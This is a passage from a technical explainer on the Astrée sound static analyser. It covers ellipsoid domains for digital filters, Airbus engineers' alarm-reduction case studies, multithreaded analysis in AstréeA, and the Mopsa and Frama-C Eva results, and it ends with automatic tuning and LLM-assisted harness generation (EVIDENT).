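Because Q is at most 37.5, X is also bounded. For a given X, Q is smallest when Y is about 1.07X, where it equals about 0.196X², so |X| is at most about 13.8 in exact arithmetic. This bound is about 1.5 times the true maximum, but it easily rules out an overflow. The ellipse also excludes the impossible swing. If X = M and Y = −M, Q is 3.2M², so M can be at most 3.4, whereas if X and Y are both M, Q is only 0.2M², and M can be as large as 13.7.

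Blanchet and colleagues state the general result for filters of the form X' := aX − bY + t with |t| ≤ t_M. If

0 < b < 1, a² < 4b, and k ≥ (t_M / (1 − √b))²,

then every iteration preserves X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k. The condition a² < 4b makes the curve an ellipse, so that a bound on Q also bounds X and Y. The condition b < 1 makes Q shrink when there is no input. If b is 1 or more, the filter's output can grow without limit, and the analyser can only bound it by the running time.

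Real filters also round. Let f be the largest relative rounding error of a floating-point number. If Q is at most k before an iteration, the analyser takes the new limit to be

( (√b + 4f * (|a|√b + b) / √(4b − a²)) * √k + (1 + f) * t_M )².

When f = 0, this is the exact rule, (√(bk) + t_M)². In single precision, f is about 6 × 10^−8. For the example filter, that raises the factor in front of √k by less than a millionth and the required k by about 0.0003. The allowance matters more when b is very close to 1, because it can push the factor above 1, and then no k works.

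The analyser can find k by widening with thresholds. With powers of ten, it would try 10, which fails because one iteration can raise Q to 13.3. It would then try 100, which holds because the new limit is 87.7. Feret's version of the domain instead calculates a candidate from the formula for k and enlarges it slightly, though this candidate is only a hint, like Astrée's guessed thresholds.

### Exchanging information between domains

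The ellipsoid domain cannot bound a filter on its own. It ignores tests, and it discards its information about a variable after any assignment other than a plain copy or a filter step. It also needs a bound on the input t, which must come from outside the domain.

The analyser can use the descriptions from two domains to tighten each other, just as it can keep only the overlap of two sound intervals, provided it never removes a state that satisfies both. Tightening them as far as possible gives the reduced product. Astrée only approximates the reduced product, because a full exchange after every instruction would be too slow.

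For a filter, the interval and ellipsoid domains pass information to each other. Before the filter assignment, the interval domain supplies the limit on t. On the first iteration, it also supplies ranges for X and Y, from which the analyser computes a starting value for k. After the assignment, the ellipsoid domain supplies the bound on X, which replaces the infinite range that the interval domain had found.

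Even a simple fact from a third domain can prevent a loss of precision. Filters usually have a reset branch that gives X and Y new values. Suppose the example filter resets both to the same sensor reading, between −10 and 10. From the two ranges alone, the analyser has to allow for X = 10 and Y = −10, which makes Q as large as 320. The ellipse must then grow to include that point, and the bound on X rises to about 40. If a third domain records that X = Y, the analyser can simplify Q to 0.2X², which is at most 20. This is below 37.5, so the bound of 13.8 still holds.

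Bertrane and colleagues describe how Astrée organises these exchanges. The domains process each instruction in a fixed order. A domain can request facts from the domains that have already run, and Astrée computes these facts only on request and then stores them. Later domains can also send useful results back to earlier ones.

If domains exchange facts right after a widening, the analysis may never terminate, because another domain may keep tightening the bound that was just widened. The designers therefore forbid circular exchanges after a widening, in which one bound tightens a second that in turn tightens the first.

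### Inputs that cancel out

Many filters use the previous input as well as the current one. Feret's simplest example computes

S := 0.999 * S + E0 − E1,

where E0 is the current input and E1 the previous one, both between −1 and 1. If the analyser treats E0 − E1 as an arbitrary number between −2 and 2, the best bound on S is 2 / (1 − 0.999) = 2,000. But the filter subtracts each input one iteration after adding it, so the two contributions almost cancel. Feret proves that if S starts at 0 it never exceeds 2.

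For filters that use two earlier outputs, his method keeps the exact contribution of the last N inputs and uses an ellipse only for the rest. He tests it on a filter that has the same coefficients as before, 1.5 and −0.7, but multiplies the three latest inputs by 0.5, −0.7 and 0.4. The ellipse alone gives a bound of 23, and the refined method gives 1.42. Increasing N tightens the bound until rounding errors in the coefficients outweigh the gain, so Astrée chooses N separately for each filter.

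Astrée splits a filter that uses more than two earlier outputs into simpler filters that use one or two, which requires factoring a polynomial. Feret points out in *Numerical Abstract Domains for Digital Filters* (2005) that the factoring can be inexact. The analyser therefore multiplies the factors out again, bounds the difference between the resulting filter and the real one, and adds that difference to the input. The final bound remains sound, though an inaccurate factorisation makes it looser.

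Feret also measured how much the filter domains contribute by running Astrée on three related programs with and without them:

| Lines of C | No filter domains | Ellipses, inputs lumped together | Recent inputs kept exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 574 alarms, 1 h 2 min | 3 alarms, 53 min | 0 alarms, 47 min |
| 216,000 | 207 alarms, 8 h 23 min | 0 alarms, 6 h 25 min | 0 alarms, 4 h 8 min |
| 379,000 | 790 alarms, 11 h 34 min | 0 alarms, 30 h 26 min | 0 alarms, 10 h 14 min |

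Every run had all the other domains switched on, so the table shows what the filter domains add to an otherwise complete analyser. The filter domains might not have removed the 790 alarms on their own.

The most precise version was also the fastest on all three programs, probably because of the number of passes through the main loop. In an earlier experiment, in the 2004 version of *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, Feret's analysis needed 69 passes without filter domains, 120 with lumped inputs and 72 with the refined method. The refined method took longer per pass than lumped inputs but needed far fewer passes.

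### Where the ellipse came from

Astrée's designers, not the analyser itself, discovered that filters need ellipses. They wrote the domain only after examining typical filters by hand, working out an invariant for each, and noticing that all the invariants had the same form. Feret says explicitly that a person has to find the general shape of the property, and Bertrane and colleagues call filters an example of "impossible automatic refinement".

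The designers could draw on existing mathematics. Control engineers have long proved systems stable by finding a quantity that shrinks at every step, usually a quadratic expression like Q. Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues note in *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems* that embedded control software often relies on linear systems, and that these have quadratic invariants. Their domain extends Feret's approach to more kinds of controller. *Applying the Z-transform for the static analysis of floating-point numerical filters* likewise uses a standard tool of signal processing to bound filters given as block diagrams.

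This helps to explain why specialisation worked so well on flight-control code. The programs implement well-understood mathematics, so a proof that the variables stay bounded already existed in some form. The analyser's designers had to recognise it in the C code and account for rounding. Programs without such a theory behind them might cause false alarms that are just as persistent, with no known invariant to remove them.

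Given the form that the designers supplied, Astrée reads a and b from the program, computes k, and applies the domain to every filter that fits, including filters in code that nobody had inspected. The invariant it found for the main loop of the A340 program fills a text file of more than 4.5 MB, with about 38,000 octagon constraints, 25,400 clock constraints and 1,900 ellipses. The file also contains more than 16,000 different floating-point constants, of which at most 550 appear in the program's text.

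## Tuning the analyser to one program: an Airbus case

Astrée's designers had made it precise for a family of programs, but a first run on a new program in that family usually raises some false alarms. In 2007 Delmas and Souyris described how engineers at Airbus removed the false alarms for one control program, which had about 200,000 lines of C and more than 10,000 global variables. A tool had generated most of the code from diagrams, and most of the generated functions were sequences of handwritten macros, short pieces of code that the compiler copies in wherever their names appear.

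One analysis took about six hours on a PC with 16 GB of memory, so the engineers could test only one or two ideas a day on the full program. The number of alarms fell as follows:

| Alarms | What the engineers had changed |
|---|---|
| 467 | First analysis |
| 327 | Astrée widened intervals less often |
| 11 | Astrée analysed an interpolation function separately for each table index |
| 0 | Not described step by step |

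### Preparing the program

Before the first analysis, the engineers had to replace or remove the parts of the program that Astrée could not read. They rewrote some assembly-language functions in C, removed others, and replaced built-in functions such as sine with simple stand-ins. They also marked the point where the program waits for the next clock tick.

A configuration file gave the range of every hardware input and limited the run to 3.6 million ticks. The engineers also set Astrée to unroll inner loops up to 15 times and to print the main loop's invariant, which lists the range Astrée found for each global variable. They used this list to trace the alarms.

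### Choosing which alarm to trace first

Each alarm message gives the file, line and columns of the suspect operation, and the chain of function calls that leads to it. One of the 467 messages reported that the result of a subtraction on line 781 of a file might be too large for a single-precision number from the fourth iteration of the main loop on. The engineers still had to find out why Astrée could not rule out this error.

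Delmas and Souyris recommend starting with operators that the program uses in many places, especially if several alarms with different call chains point to the same operator. They also suggest starting with alarms early in the data flow. Because imprecision spreads, one repair in either case may remove many later alarms.

To find the cause of an alarm, the engineer works backwards from it. The diagrams help because many of their arrows stand for global variables. The engineer writes the computed range next to each arrow and looks for a place where the range suddenly grows for no apparent reason. The cause is either a bug or imprecise analysis at that place.

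For the subtraction on line 781, this led back through two uses of a macro called SYNC:

| Place in the data flow | Range computed by Astrée |
|---|---|
| Input of the first SYNC | −4,967 to 6,738 |
| Output of the first SYNC, input of the second | −1,000,000 to 1,418,510 |
| Output of the second SYNC | −3.4 × 10^38 to 3.4 × 10^38 |

The first SYNC made the range about 200 times wider, and the second extended it to the full single-precision range.

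The printed ranges were not always enough. The variable that fed the second SYNC had several other uses in the program, so its printed range covered every use. The engineers had to read the source code to find that, at this point, the variable was a copy of the first SYNC's output.

### Widening less often

The code of SYNC shows that it changes over gradually from one signal to another. When a switch flips, the macro stores the gap between the new signal and its current output. It then shrinks the gap to zero over a fixed number of ticks, which is 17 for the second SYNC. If P is the new signal, X the output, D the stored gap and n the number of ticks left, the calculation is

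```
when the switch flips:  D := P − X;  n := 17
on each later tick:     n := n − 1;  X := P − D * n / 17
```

until n reaches 0, after which X equals P.

The program computes D from X and X from D, so a wider range for one leads to a wider range for the other, but intervals can still bound both. If P always stays between −p and p, then X stays between −33p and 33p, and D between −34p and 34p. When the switch flips, D can be at most p + 33p = 34p. On each later tick, n is at most 16, so X can be at most p + 34p * 16/17 = 33p. For the second SYNC, p is about 1.42 million, which keeps X below about 47 million in exact arithmetic, far too small to overflow. The interval domain could therefore express a good enough invariant, but Astrée had not found it.

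The engineers wrote small programs around SYNC and saw that a wider input range made the output range grow by a larger factor. Astrée had no option for analysing the macro more precisely, so they sent an example to its developers, who found that Astrée was widening too often. Probably the bounds on X and D were pushing each other past one threshold after another, as the bounds on X and Y did in the earlier example of delayed widening.

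The developers delivered a new version with an option that makes Astrée widen unstable intervals k times less often:

`--fewer-widening-steps-in-intervals 2`

With k = 2, the alarms disappeared from the small programs. All the alarms related to SYNC then disappeared from the full program, leaving 327 alarms. In their companion paper on what appears to be the same program, Souyris and Delmas say they had tuned both loop unrolling and widening by this point, so the new option may not account for the whole drop.

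### Testing a repair on a reduced example

Many of the remaining alarms came from `G_P`, a function that looks up values in a table and interpolates between them. The program calls it in many places. To study the problem without waiting six hours for each result, the engineers built a reduced example, a small program that contains only the suspect code.

Their example contained one call to `G_P` with its tables and two inputs. They declared both inputs volatile, meaning their values may change at any moment, and gave them the ranges Astrée had computed on the full program. One ranged from about −37.6 to 37.6, and the other from about −199.2 to 199.2. An engineer can quickly try directives and options on an example this small, or change the code to see what causes the alarm.

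The reduced example raised the same alarms as the full program, all at the last instruction of `G_P`, which divides by

C2[G2] − C2[R3].

C2 is a table of constants, and G2 is always R3 + 1, so the divisor is the difference between two neighbouring entries. Each entry exceeds the previous one by more than 1, so the divisor is never zero and the alarms are false.

A made-up table with entries 0, 5, 20 and 45 shows what went wrong. If Astrée considers all values of R3 together, C2[R3] is between 0 and 20 and C2[G2] is between 5 and 45. Subtracting these intervals gives a divisor in [−15, 45], which contains zero. If Astrée considers one value of R3 at a time, the divisor is 5, 15 or 25.

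The engineers therefore used trace partitioning to keep the values of R3 apart:

```
__ASTREE_partition_begin((R3));
G2 = R3 + 1;
... compute Z1 and Z2 ...
return (Z2*(Y2-C2[R3]) + Z1*(C2[G2]-Y2)) / (C2[G2]-C2[R3]);
__ASTREE_partition_merge(());
```

They placed the first directive after the last instruction that writes to R3, and the second after the last one that reads it. Astrée therefore keeps the cases apart only where this can help.

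The alarms disappeared from the reduced example, but this did not prove that they would disappear from the full program. The example contained only one of the many calls to `G_P`, and other calls may use different tables. An engineer reducing a program can also leave out code that matters or copy a range that is too narrow. For instance, a range copied from the printed invariant may be too narrow because the invariant does not cover the first few iterations of the main loop, which Astrée analyses separately.

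Astrée's operators are not monotonic, so an alarm from the full program may be missing from even an accurate reduced example before the engineer has changed anything. Delmas and Souyris say that this hardly ever happens, and that it would suggest, but not prove, that the alarm is false.

The engineers therefore put the directives into the real `G_P` and analysed the full program again. All the alarms inside the function disappeared, as did many that depended on its results. This one change removed 316 alarms and left 11.

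### How one real error can hide others

Airbus used Astrée to prove that the program had no run-time errors. The engineers therefore had to resolve every alarm, even if only a few remained, because Astrée ignores some executions after raising an alarm.

The earlier array example shows the danger. Astrée warns about the write outside the array, but not about the division by zero that the write can cause.

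Souyris and Delmas give an even simpler case, in which X is an integer from 0 to 10 and the program computes

```
Y = 1/X;
Z = 1/X;
```

Astrée warns only about the first division. An execution with X = 0 would have stopped there, so X must be in [1, 10] at the second division.

*Varieties of Static Analyzers* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) explains why Astrée works this way. A write outside an array can change any part of memory, including the program's own instructions, so no analyser can usefully predict what happens next. Astrée treats errors with a limited set of outcomes, such as integer overflow, differently. After an overflow, it continues with every value the variable could hold, so it still covers whatever the program does next.

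A false alarm cannot hide a real error. If Astrée warns of a division by zero that never happens in a real execution, it excludes no real executions by assuming that the division succeeded. But after a true alarm for an unpredictable error, Astrée's conclusions may no longer hold for the executions in which the error occurs.

Engineers don't know in advance which alarms are true, so they have to investigate all of them. If they find a real error, they must correct the program and analyse it again, as Kästner and colleagues point out. The new analysis may raise alarms that the error had hidden.

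### The last 11 alarms

Delmas and Souyris describe one of the last 11 alarms as "obviously not a false alarm". In simplified form, the code is

```
if PM1 < 25 or PM2 < 25 then S := 9216
else S := 460800 / (PM1 + PM2)
```

The program reaches the division only if PM1 and PM2 are both at least 25 when it tests them. But PM1 and PM2 are hardware registers, and the engineers had declared them volatile. The program reads each register once for the test and again for the division, and the value may change between the two reads. Astrée therefore computed a range of 0 to 131,070 for the sum and warned of a division by zero. Delmas and Souyris don't say how Airbus resolved this alarm.

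Souyris and Delmas describe another true alarm from the same stage, on an instruction that adds two constants:

`MODULE_NUMBER = 0x80000000 + 0x38343031;`

The sum is 3,090,427,953, but `MODULE_NUMBER` is a signed 32-bit integer and can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this predictably, but the C standard leaves the result to the compiler. Souyris and Delmas suggest replacing the first constant with `(-2147483647-1)`, which is probably what the programmer meant.

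The two papers word the final result differently. Delmas and Souyris report that a non-expert user from industry reduced the number of alarms to zero. In the companion paper, Souyris and Delmas report that such a user reduced the number of false alarms to zero. The difference matters because a more precise analysis can remove only false alarms. At least two of the last 11 alarms were true, so greater precision alone cannot explain a drop to zero alarms.

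### Hints and trusted facts

Souyris and Delmas say that tuning is sound as long as the user supplies only hints, which Astrée checks, and facts about the program's environment. Both can remove alarms, but only the facts can make the result wrong. The Airbus engineers used both, for example:

```
__ASTREE_partition_begin((R3));
__ASTREE_known_fact((y <= 1.0));
```

The first directive is a hint to analyse the values of R3 one at a time, but Astrée still has to show that the division is safe for each value.

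Cousot and colleagues give a hint that helps with a different kind of loop:

```
x := 100; b := true
while b:
    x := x − 1
    b := (x > 0)
```

The loop stops when x reaches 0, but Astrée warns that x might fall below the smallest possible integer, because it has not recorded how b and x are related. The user can add `__ASTREE_boolean_pack((b,x))`, which makes Astrée track the two variables together in a decision tree. Astrée then works out the relation without the user having to specify it, and the alarm disappears.

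The `known_fact` directive in the stand-in for the sine function gives Astrée a trusted fact, that the result y is never more than 1. Suppose an engineer typed 0.1 instead of 1.0, and the program later divided by y − 0.5. Astrée would calculate that the divisor is always between −1.5 and −0.4, and would give no warning. But a real sine can be 0.5, and the program would then divide by zero.

At Airbus, the hints included the partitioning, the widening option and the unrolling of inner loops. The trusted facts included the ranges of the hardware inputs, the limits on sine and cosine, and the maximum running time. The C rewrites of the assembly functions are in effect trusted facts too, because the proof covers the real program only if they allow for everything the originals can do.

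The maximum running time can affect the result a great deal. Cousot and colleagues analyse a program that repeatedly replaces a number with a weighted average of its recent values. The weights are 0.50000001, 0.30000001 and 0.20000001, which add up to slightly more than 1, so the number can grow a little on each tick. At 100 ticks per second, Astrée gives these bounds on its size:

| Assumed maximum running time | Bound |
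|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.71 |
| 100 hours | 215 |
| 1,000 hours | 2.1 × 10^23 |

If the user sets a limit of ten hours but the computer runs for 100, the number may exceed the bound that Astrée proved.

If a directive gives the wrong range for a hardware input in the full analysis, the proof could be invalid. The engineers also used this directive in a reduced example, where they copied most of the ranges from Astrée's own results. A wrong range there could mislead them about the cause of an alarm, but it would not affect the final proof, which rests on the analysis of the full program.

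Bertrane and colleagues count 148 command-line options and 32 directives in a later version of Astrée. They distinguish settings that change Astrée's assumptions about the program from those that change only the precision of the analysis, and they ask users to review the assumptions with great care.

### When the user runs out of options

Delmas and Souyris also analysed a program that converts data from one format to another, at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. Like the control program, it is synchronous, but it does very little floating-point arithmetic, and tables of constants determine most of its control flow. Bertrane and colleagues report that it has 60,000 lines. Astrée raised few false alarms on it, but one was hard to remove.

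The program has a table in which each row gives the starting position and number of entries of a section of a long list. The list has room for 8,192 entries, but the real data ends at position 1,118 and the rest is filled with the number 2^32 − 1. The program reads the entries in a section and converts each one to a code between 0 and 66. Astrée warned that the program might read the filler, which is not a valid code.

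The engineers traced the alarm to the ranges that Astrée had computed:

- The starting position is between 0 and 1,117.
- The number of entries is between 2 and 342.
- The last position read could therefore be as high as 1,117 + 341 = 1,458.

No real section is that long and starts that late. The engineers checked that the program never reads past position 1,118, so the alarm was false.

Astrée needed a tighter limit on the sum of the starting position and the number of entries. The octagon domain can express such a limit, but the one it had found was 1,459, because Astrée had merged the rows of the table too early. The engineers added partitioning directives so that Astrée would analyse one row at a time, which lowered the limit to 1,119.

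The engineers had found the right invariant and got Astrée to prove it, but they could not make the interval domain use it, so the alarm remained. They had no other setting to try. Astrée's developers then slightly improved how the octagon and interval domains exchange information, and the alarm disappeared.

### A close relationship with the supplier

Airbus had also needed the developers' help with SYNC, in a program well inside the family. Delmas and Souyris conclude that a specialised analyser requires a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier. The customer has to tell the supplier how its programs are structured, how they run, how large they are and what they compute, and provide representative examples. The supplier has to be ready to improve the analyser, for instance by adding a new abstract domain, whenever the existing settings are not enough.

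This can happen even after the tuning has succeeded, because a change to the program may make the analysis too imprecise again. Kästner and colleagues, however, report that the settings rarely have to change as a program evolves. Some of these researchers work for AbsInt, which sells Astrée. Neither paper gives figures for how often users have to adjust the settings.

Bertrane and colleagues go further and say that users can adapt Astrée to any program in a supported family without help from its designers. They cite the Airbus work as evidence, but users could do this for the control program only after the developers had added the widening option. Later users have that option from the start. Bertrane and colleagues report between 0 and 13 alarms on eight programs and program fragments from two avionics families, the longest with 808,800 lines.

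Users also need some skill. Souyris and Delmas say the engineers succeeded because they were comfortable reading code and had learned the principles behind the analyser. The engineers only had to give Astrée a few clues about how to find the program's invariant, rather than write it themselves.

In 2007 Airbus hoped to pass Astrée on to its regular software teams, which would need a commercial version with long-term support. AbsInt has sold one since 2009. Its customers can choose which abstract domains to use, but Kästner and colleagues note that adding a new domain requires a new release.

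## Programs outside the family, and automatic tuning

The Airbus control programs on which Astrée reached zero false alarms run as a single sequence of instructions. Many other aircraft programs have several threads, parts of a program that run side by side and share memory. Miné and Delmas (2015) explain in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* that Airbus uses such programs mainly for less safety-critical functions. These programs rely heavily on text buffers, pointers and linked lists. Astrée was not sound for multithreaded programs, because another thread can change a shared variable between any two instructions.

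École Normale Supérieure and Airbus extended Astrée to a new family of programs, each with about a dozen threads and more than 1.5 million lines of C, and called the extension AstréeA. *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, the project summary from the funding agency ANR, gives the goal as zero false alarms, through the same gradual refinement that had worked for Astrée.

### Analysing each thread against a summary of the others

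The operating system's scheduler can interrupt a thread almost anywhere and switch to another, so a sound analysis has to cover every order in which the instructions could run. Two threads of 100 instructions each can interleave in about 9 × 10^58 ways, which is too many to try one by one. AstréeA analyses each thread separately, together with a summary of the values that the other threads may store in shared variables.

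Miné, Mauborgne and colleagues (2016), in *Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level*, illustrate this with two threads that share a variable x, which starts at 0:

```
producer, repeatedly:            consumer, repeatedly:
    lock                             lock
    x := x + 1                       if x > 0 then x := x − 1
    if x > 100 then x := 100         unlock
    unlock
```

Only one thread at a time can hold the lock, and the other has to wait for it. AstréeA finds the range of x in rounds:

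1. It analyses each thread as if it were alone. The producer stores values from 1 to 101 in x. The consumer stores nothing, because x is always 0.
2. It analyses the consumer again, now allowing for the producer's values. The value 101 exists only while the producer holds the lock, so the consumer can find at most 100, and it stores values from 0 to 99.
3. It analyses the producer with the consumer's values added. The producer still stores only 1 to 101, so the summaries have stopped changing and the analysis ends.

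This proves that x stays between 0 and 100, except just after the addition, when it can be 101. The result is sound because the last round covers every value that one thread can pass to another. Widening ensures that the rounds end. Miné and colleagues found that about six rounds were usually enough, regardless of the program's size.

### Sharper summaries and a model of the scheduler

The first version of AstréeA summarised each thread's writes to each variable as one interval, which covered every value the thread might store there at any time. The analysis took a few tens of hours and raised tens of thousands of alarms.

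These summaries discard any relation between two shared variables. Miné's *Thread-Modular Analysis of Concurrent Programs* gives an example in which x and y both start at 0. One thread repeatedly takes the lock and adds 1 to x if x < y. The other takes the lock and adds 1, 2 or 3 to y if y < 100. In reality x never exceeds y, but separate intervals allow x = 102 together with y = 0. If the program used y − x as an array index, the analyser would therefore warn of a negative index.

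AstréeA's designers removed this imprecision by adding lock invariants, relations that are true whenever no thread holds the lock. A thread that holds the lock may break the relation but must restore it before releasing the lock. Here the relation is x ≤ y, which the octagon domain can express. The designers also made AstréeA record which variables the threads only increase. If a thread finds that x < y, and the other threads can only increase y, x < y is still true after they run.

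Some programs are safe only because of the scheduler. Locking takes time, and Miné and Delmas report that programmers sometimes save that time by relying on priorities. In a variant of the producer example, the producer has the higher priority. It checks that the lock is free and then changes x without taking the lock. This is safe on a single processor core with strict priorities, because the consumer cannot run again until the producer pauses. An analyser that allows for every possible interruption has to warn of a data race, in which two threads access the same variable at once and at least one of them writes to it. An analyser with a model of the scheduler can rule the interruption out.

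The scheduler model is an optional assumption that the analyser does not check. If Airbus moved the program to a multicore processor, both threads could run at the same time and the proof would no longer apply. Miné and colleagues say that for such processors the analyser has to ignore priorities to stay sound. The analysis also depends on a model of the operating system, written in about 4,000 lines of C for the standard these avionics programs use.

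By about 2015 the number of alarms had fallen to about a thousand. *AstréeA* attributes the reduction to the better summaries, the scheduler model, and new numeric and memory domains for patterns that had not occurred in flight-control code, but does not report how much each contributed.

### Results on new programs

In 2016 Miné and colleagues published results for five avionics programs, as the percentage of lines on which the analyser raised no alarm. The number of lines with alarms follows from their figures:

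| Lines of C | Lines without alarms | Lines with alarms (approximate) | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million | 99.94% | 1,300 | 24 h |
| 1.9 million | 99.56% | 8,400 | 154 h |
| 2.2 million | 99.52% | 10,600 | 160 h |
| 31,800 | 97.28% | 860 | 50 min |
| 33,100 | 97.18% | 930 | 35 h |

The first program is probably the one the designers refined AstréeA on, since its count is close to the earlier figure of a thousand. The other two large programs have six to eight times as many lines with alarms, although they are about the same size and also come from avionics. Even with percentages above 99.5, reviewing 8,400 alarms at half an hour each would take one person more than two years.

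Miné and colleagues, some of whom work for AbsInt, also tried three car programs:

| Lines of C | Code reached by the analysis | Alarms about run-time errors | Alarms about threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177,576 | 78% | 692 | 6 |
| 358,335 | 97% | 1,796 | 15,967 |
| 1,655,384 | 46% | 1,743 | 5,759 |

The first of these has about one run-time alarm per 257 lines, roughly twenty times the rate that Astrée's designers reported for new programs in the flight-control family. Some of these alarms may be true, and all six thread alarms on this program were. Most of the 15,967 thread alarms on the second program probably arise because it protects its shared data by switching interrupts off and on, which the analyser could not yet handle precisely.

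The 46% for the third program is more worrying than its alarm count. Because parts of the program were missing and the analyser had incomplete information about the program's surroundings, it classified more than half of the code as unreachable. It raises no alarms in such code, so the count could well go up with a complete model.

AbsInt now sells Astrée with support for threads. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis* advertises "very few or even zero false alarms" after tuning, but this is a vendor's claim about what users can achieve, not a measured rate.

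### General-purpose sound analysers

Mopsa is an open-source analyser for C and Python, built partly by people who had worked on Astrée. It came first in the category for software systems at the 2024 Software Verification Competition, where the organisers run the tools on a common set of programs and score them by fixed rules. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2024), in *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers*, argue that a raw count of alarms says little about precision, because a longer or more complicated program gives an analyser more to prove. They report selectivity instead:

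selectivity = checks proved safe / all checks.

In their example, a loop adds 1 to both x and y in each iteration and stops when x reaches a limit. Intervals can prove that x doesn't overflow but can't prove the same for y, so selectivity is 50%. Polyhedra can relate y to x, which raises selectivity to 100%.

Mopsa proves 96% to 99.7% of the checks on most of the standard Unix commands in its test suite. On `fmt`, which reformats text, it proves 87% and leaves 2,688 warnings. It proves 85% to 90% on three Python libraries partly written in C. Even on `true`, which normally only reports success, about 30 of 10,774 checks remain unproved. These figures include a check once for every chain of function calls that leads to it, so a person would have fewer places in the code to review than there are warnings.

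Monat and colleagues also ran Mopsa on thousands of small test programs whose errors are already known. With a fast configuration that doesn't track relations between variables, it was fully precise on 22% of the tests for stack buffer overflows, 78% for integer overflows, and 100% for freeing memory twice. A slower configuration would probably give better results.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Frama-C's Eva plug-in, another sound analyser for C, a harder test on Linux kernel drivers. Because a precise analysis of the whole kernel is impractical, they ran Eva on only the code relevant to each warning. Eva ruled out 102 (64%) of 160 false alarms that two other tools had raised. In 22 of the remaining 58, the code Eva analysed contained the necessary safety check, but Eva could not use it to rule out the error.

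Precision can also drop when a program changes. *Interactive Abstract Interpretation* (Erhard, Saan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Goblint, a sound analyser for C programs with threads, saves time by reusing its earlier results after an edit. Suppose a thread stores 1 in a shared variable and the developer changes this to 2. If the analyser keeps its old summary of the variable's values and adds to it, it still treats 1 as a possible value, which may cause a false alarm. Erhard and colleagues therefore have the analyser discard and rebuild such summaries when the code behind them changes.

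So none of these analysers comes close to zero alarms on general code unless someone refines the analyser. At Airbus, experts spent years on that work, which raises the question of whether software could do it.

### Choosing settings automatically

A bad hint cannot make a sound analyser miss an error, so the guarantee holds whether a person or a program supplies the hints. A program can try settings at random and keep whichever gives the fewest alarms. Astrée already chooses many of its variable packs and partitioning points automatically.

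The simplest automatic method is to start with a fast setting and then try a slower one. Li and colleagues first run Eva at precision level 1 for up to three minutes. If that run finishes, they run Eva again at level 11 for up to 15 minutes. If the second run doesn't finish in time, they keep the first result.

More computing time doesn't always help, so the software has to compare the results. Monat and colleagues replaced one implementation of the polyhedron domain with another and compared 139 analyses of Unix commands. The change removed 32 alarms but added 2, and it made the analyses 36% slower.

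Settings can only select from what the analyser's designers have built. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (2025) notes that a handwritten transfer function always returns the same description for a given input, although infinitely many others would also be sound. It proposes transfer functions that can be adjusted during the analysis, using gradients to improve the result while keeping every intermediate description sound. This can help because rules that are each ideal for one instruction may be imprecise for a sequence. For example, exact interval steps gave [−0.2, 1] for X − 0.2 * X instead of [0, 0.8].

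A language model can also write new transfer functions. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) does this for neural network analysis. The program ProveSound tries to prove that each candidate meets the soundness condition. If the proof fails, a cost function measures how far the candidate is from being sound. For X − 0.2 * X, for example, a rule that returns [0, 0.79] misses fewer possible values than one that returns [0, 0.5], so it is a better starting point for the next attempt. The search stops when the cost reaches zero.

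Such a proof guarantees soundness but not precision, since a rule that always returns "any number" would pass. People still have to measure whether a generated rule removes false alarms.

An invariant proposed by a language model is even easier to check, because the analyser can test it as it would a guessed widening threshold. The proof does not depend on how the model produced the invariant.

### Using a language model to prepare the analysis

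Li and colleagues used a language model in a riskier way. In their system, EVIDENT, the model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the data a piece of driver code needs and then calls that code. Eva analyses the harness together with the driver code, and EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if Eva proves that the error cannot occur.

The danger is that Eva analyses the harness and not the kernel. If the harness leaves out the input that triggers a bug, Eva will correctly prove that the harness is safe, and EVIDENT will dismiss a real bug. Li and colleagues give an example from an Android sound driver, simplified here:

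```
if (value > 16) return error;
int n = value;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) items[i] = ...;
```

The array has 16 entries, at positions 0 to 15, and the test in the first line doesn't fully protect it. An attacker can choose `value`, which is a 64-bit number, while `n` has only 32 bits. If `value` is −4,294,967,279, it passes the test, and the conversion to 32 bits turns it into 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, past the end of the array. A human review and an earlier filter based on language models had both missed this bug.

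A model writing a harness could easily make the same mistake by assuming that `value` is between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore doesn't let the model choose numeric inputs. Each one must range over everything its type allows. EVIDENT then checks the harness for three common faults:

- The harness narrows an input before calling the driver, for instance with a test of its own.
- Eva never reaches the suspect operation. This happened when a model built a data structure with the wrong layout, so that the analysis broke off early. Eva then gave no alarm at the suspect operation only because it had never analysed it.
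- The analysis reaches the suspect operation but skips part of the route that the original warning described.

If a harness fails a check, the model gets the error and tries again. If it cannot repair the harness, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

The test set contained 200 warnings about Android drivers: 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. Run with each of four language models, EVIDENT dismissed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. It did best with GPT-5.5, which left 98 of the 200 warnings for people to review. Each attempt cost about $0.50, and the analysis took about ten minutes per warning.

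This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't make EVIDENT sound. The three checks can miss other mistakes in a harness, so the harness acts as a trusted fact. Even if EVIDENT lost 7% of real bugs on average, it would lose none out of 40 about one time in twenty. The bugs were also similar, since 39 of them came from one detection tool and two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues had debugged their checks on the same 200 warnings, though with harnesses from a different model. A test on new drivers would be more convincing.

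### Letting software dismiss alarms directly

Researchers have tried for years to train classifiers that predict which warnings are worth reading, and by 2021 some seemed nearly perfect. One line of work used 23 facts about each warning, such as the age of the file and the number of recently added lines, and reported that its classifiers found up to 96% of the important warnings.

Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, found two mistakes behind these results. Some of the 23 facts were based on the share of warnings in the same file that had turned out to be important, and that share was calculated using the answers the classifier was supposed to predict. Many warnings in the test data were also in the training data, and removing these duplicates cut the test data from 15,695 warnings to 2,615. With both mistakes corrected, the classifiers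 did little better than labelling every warning important.

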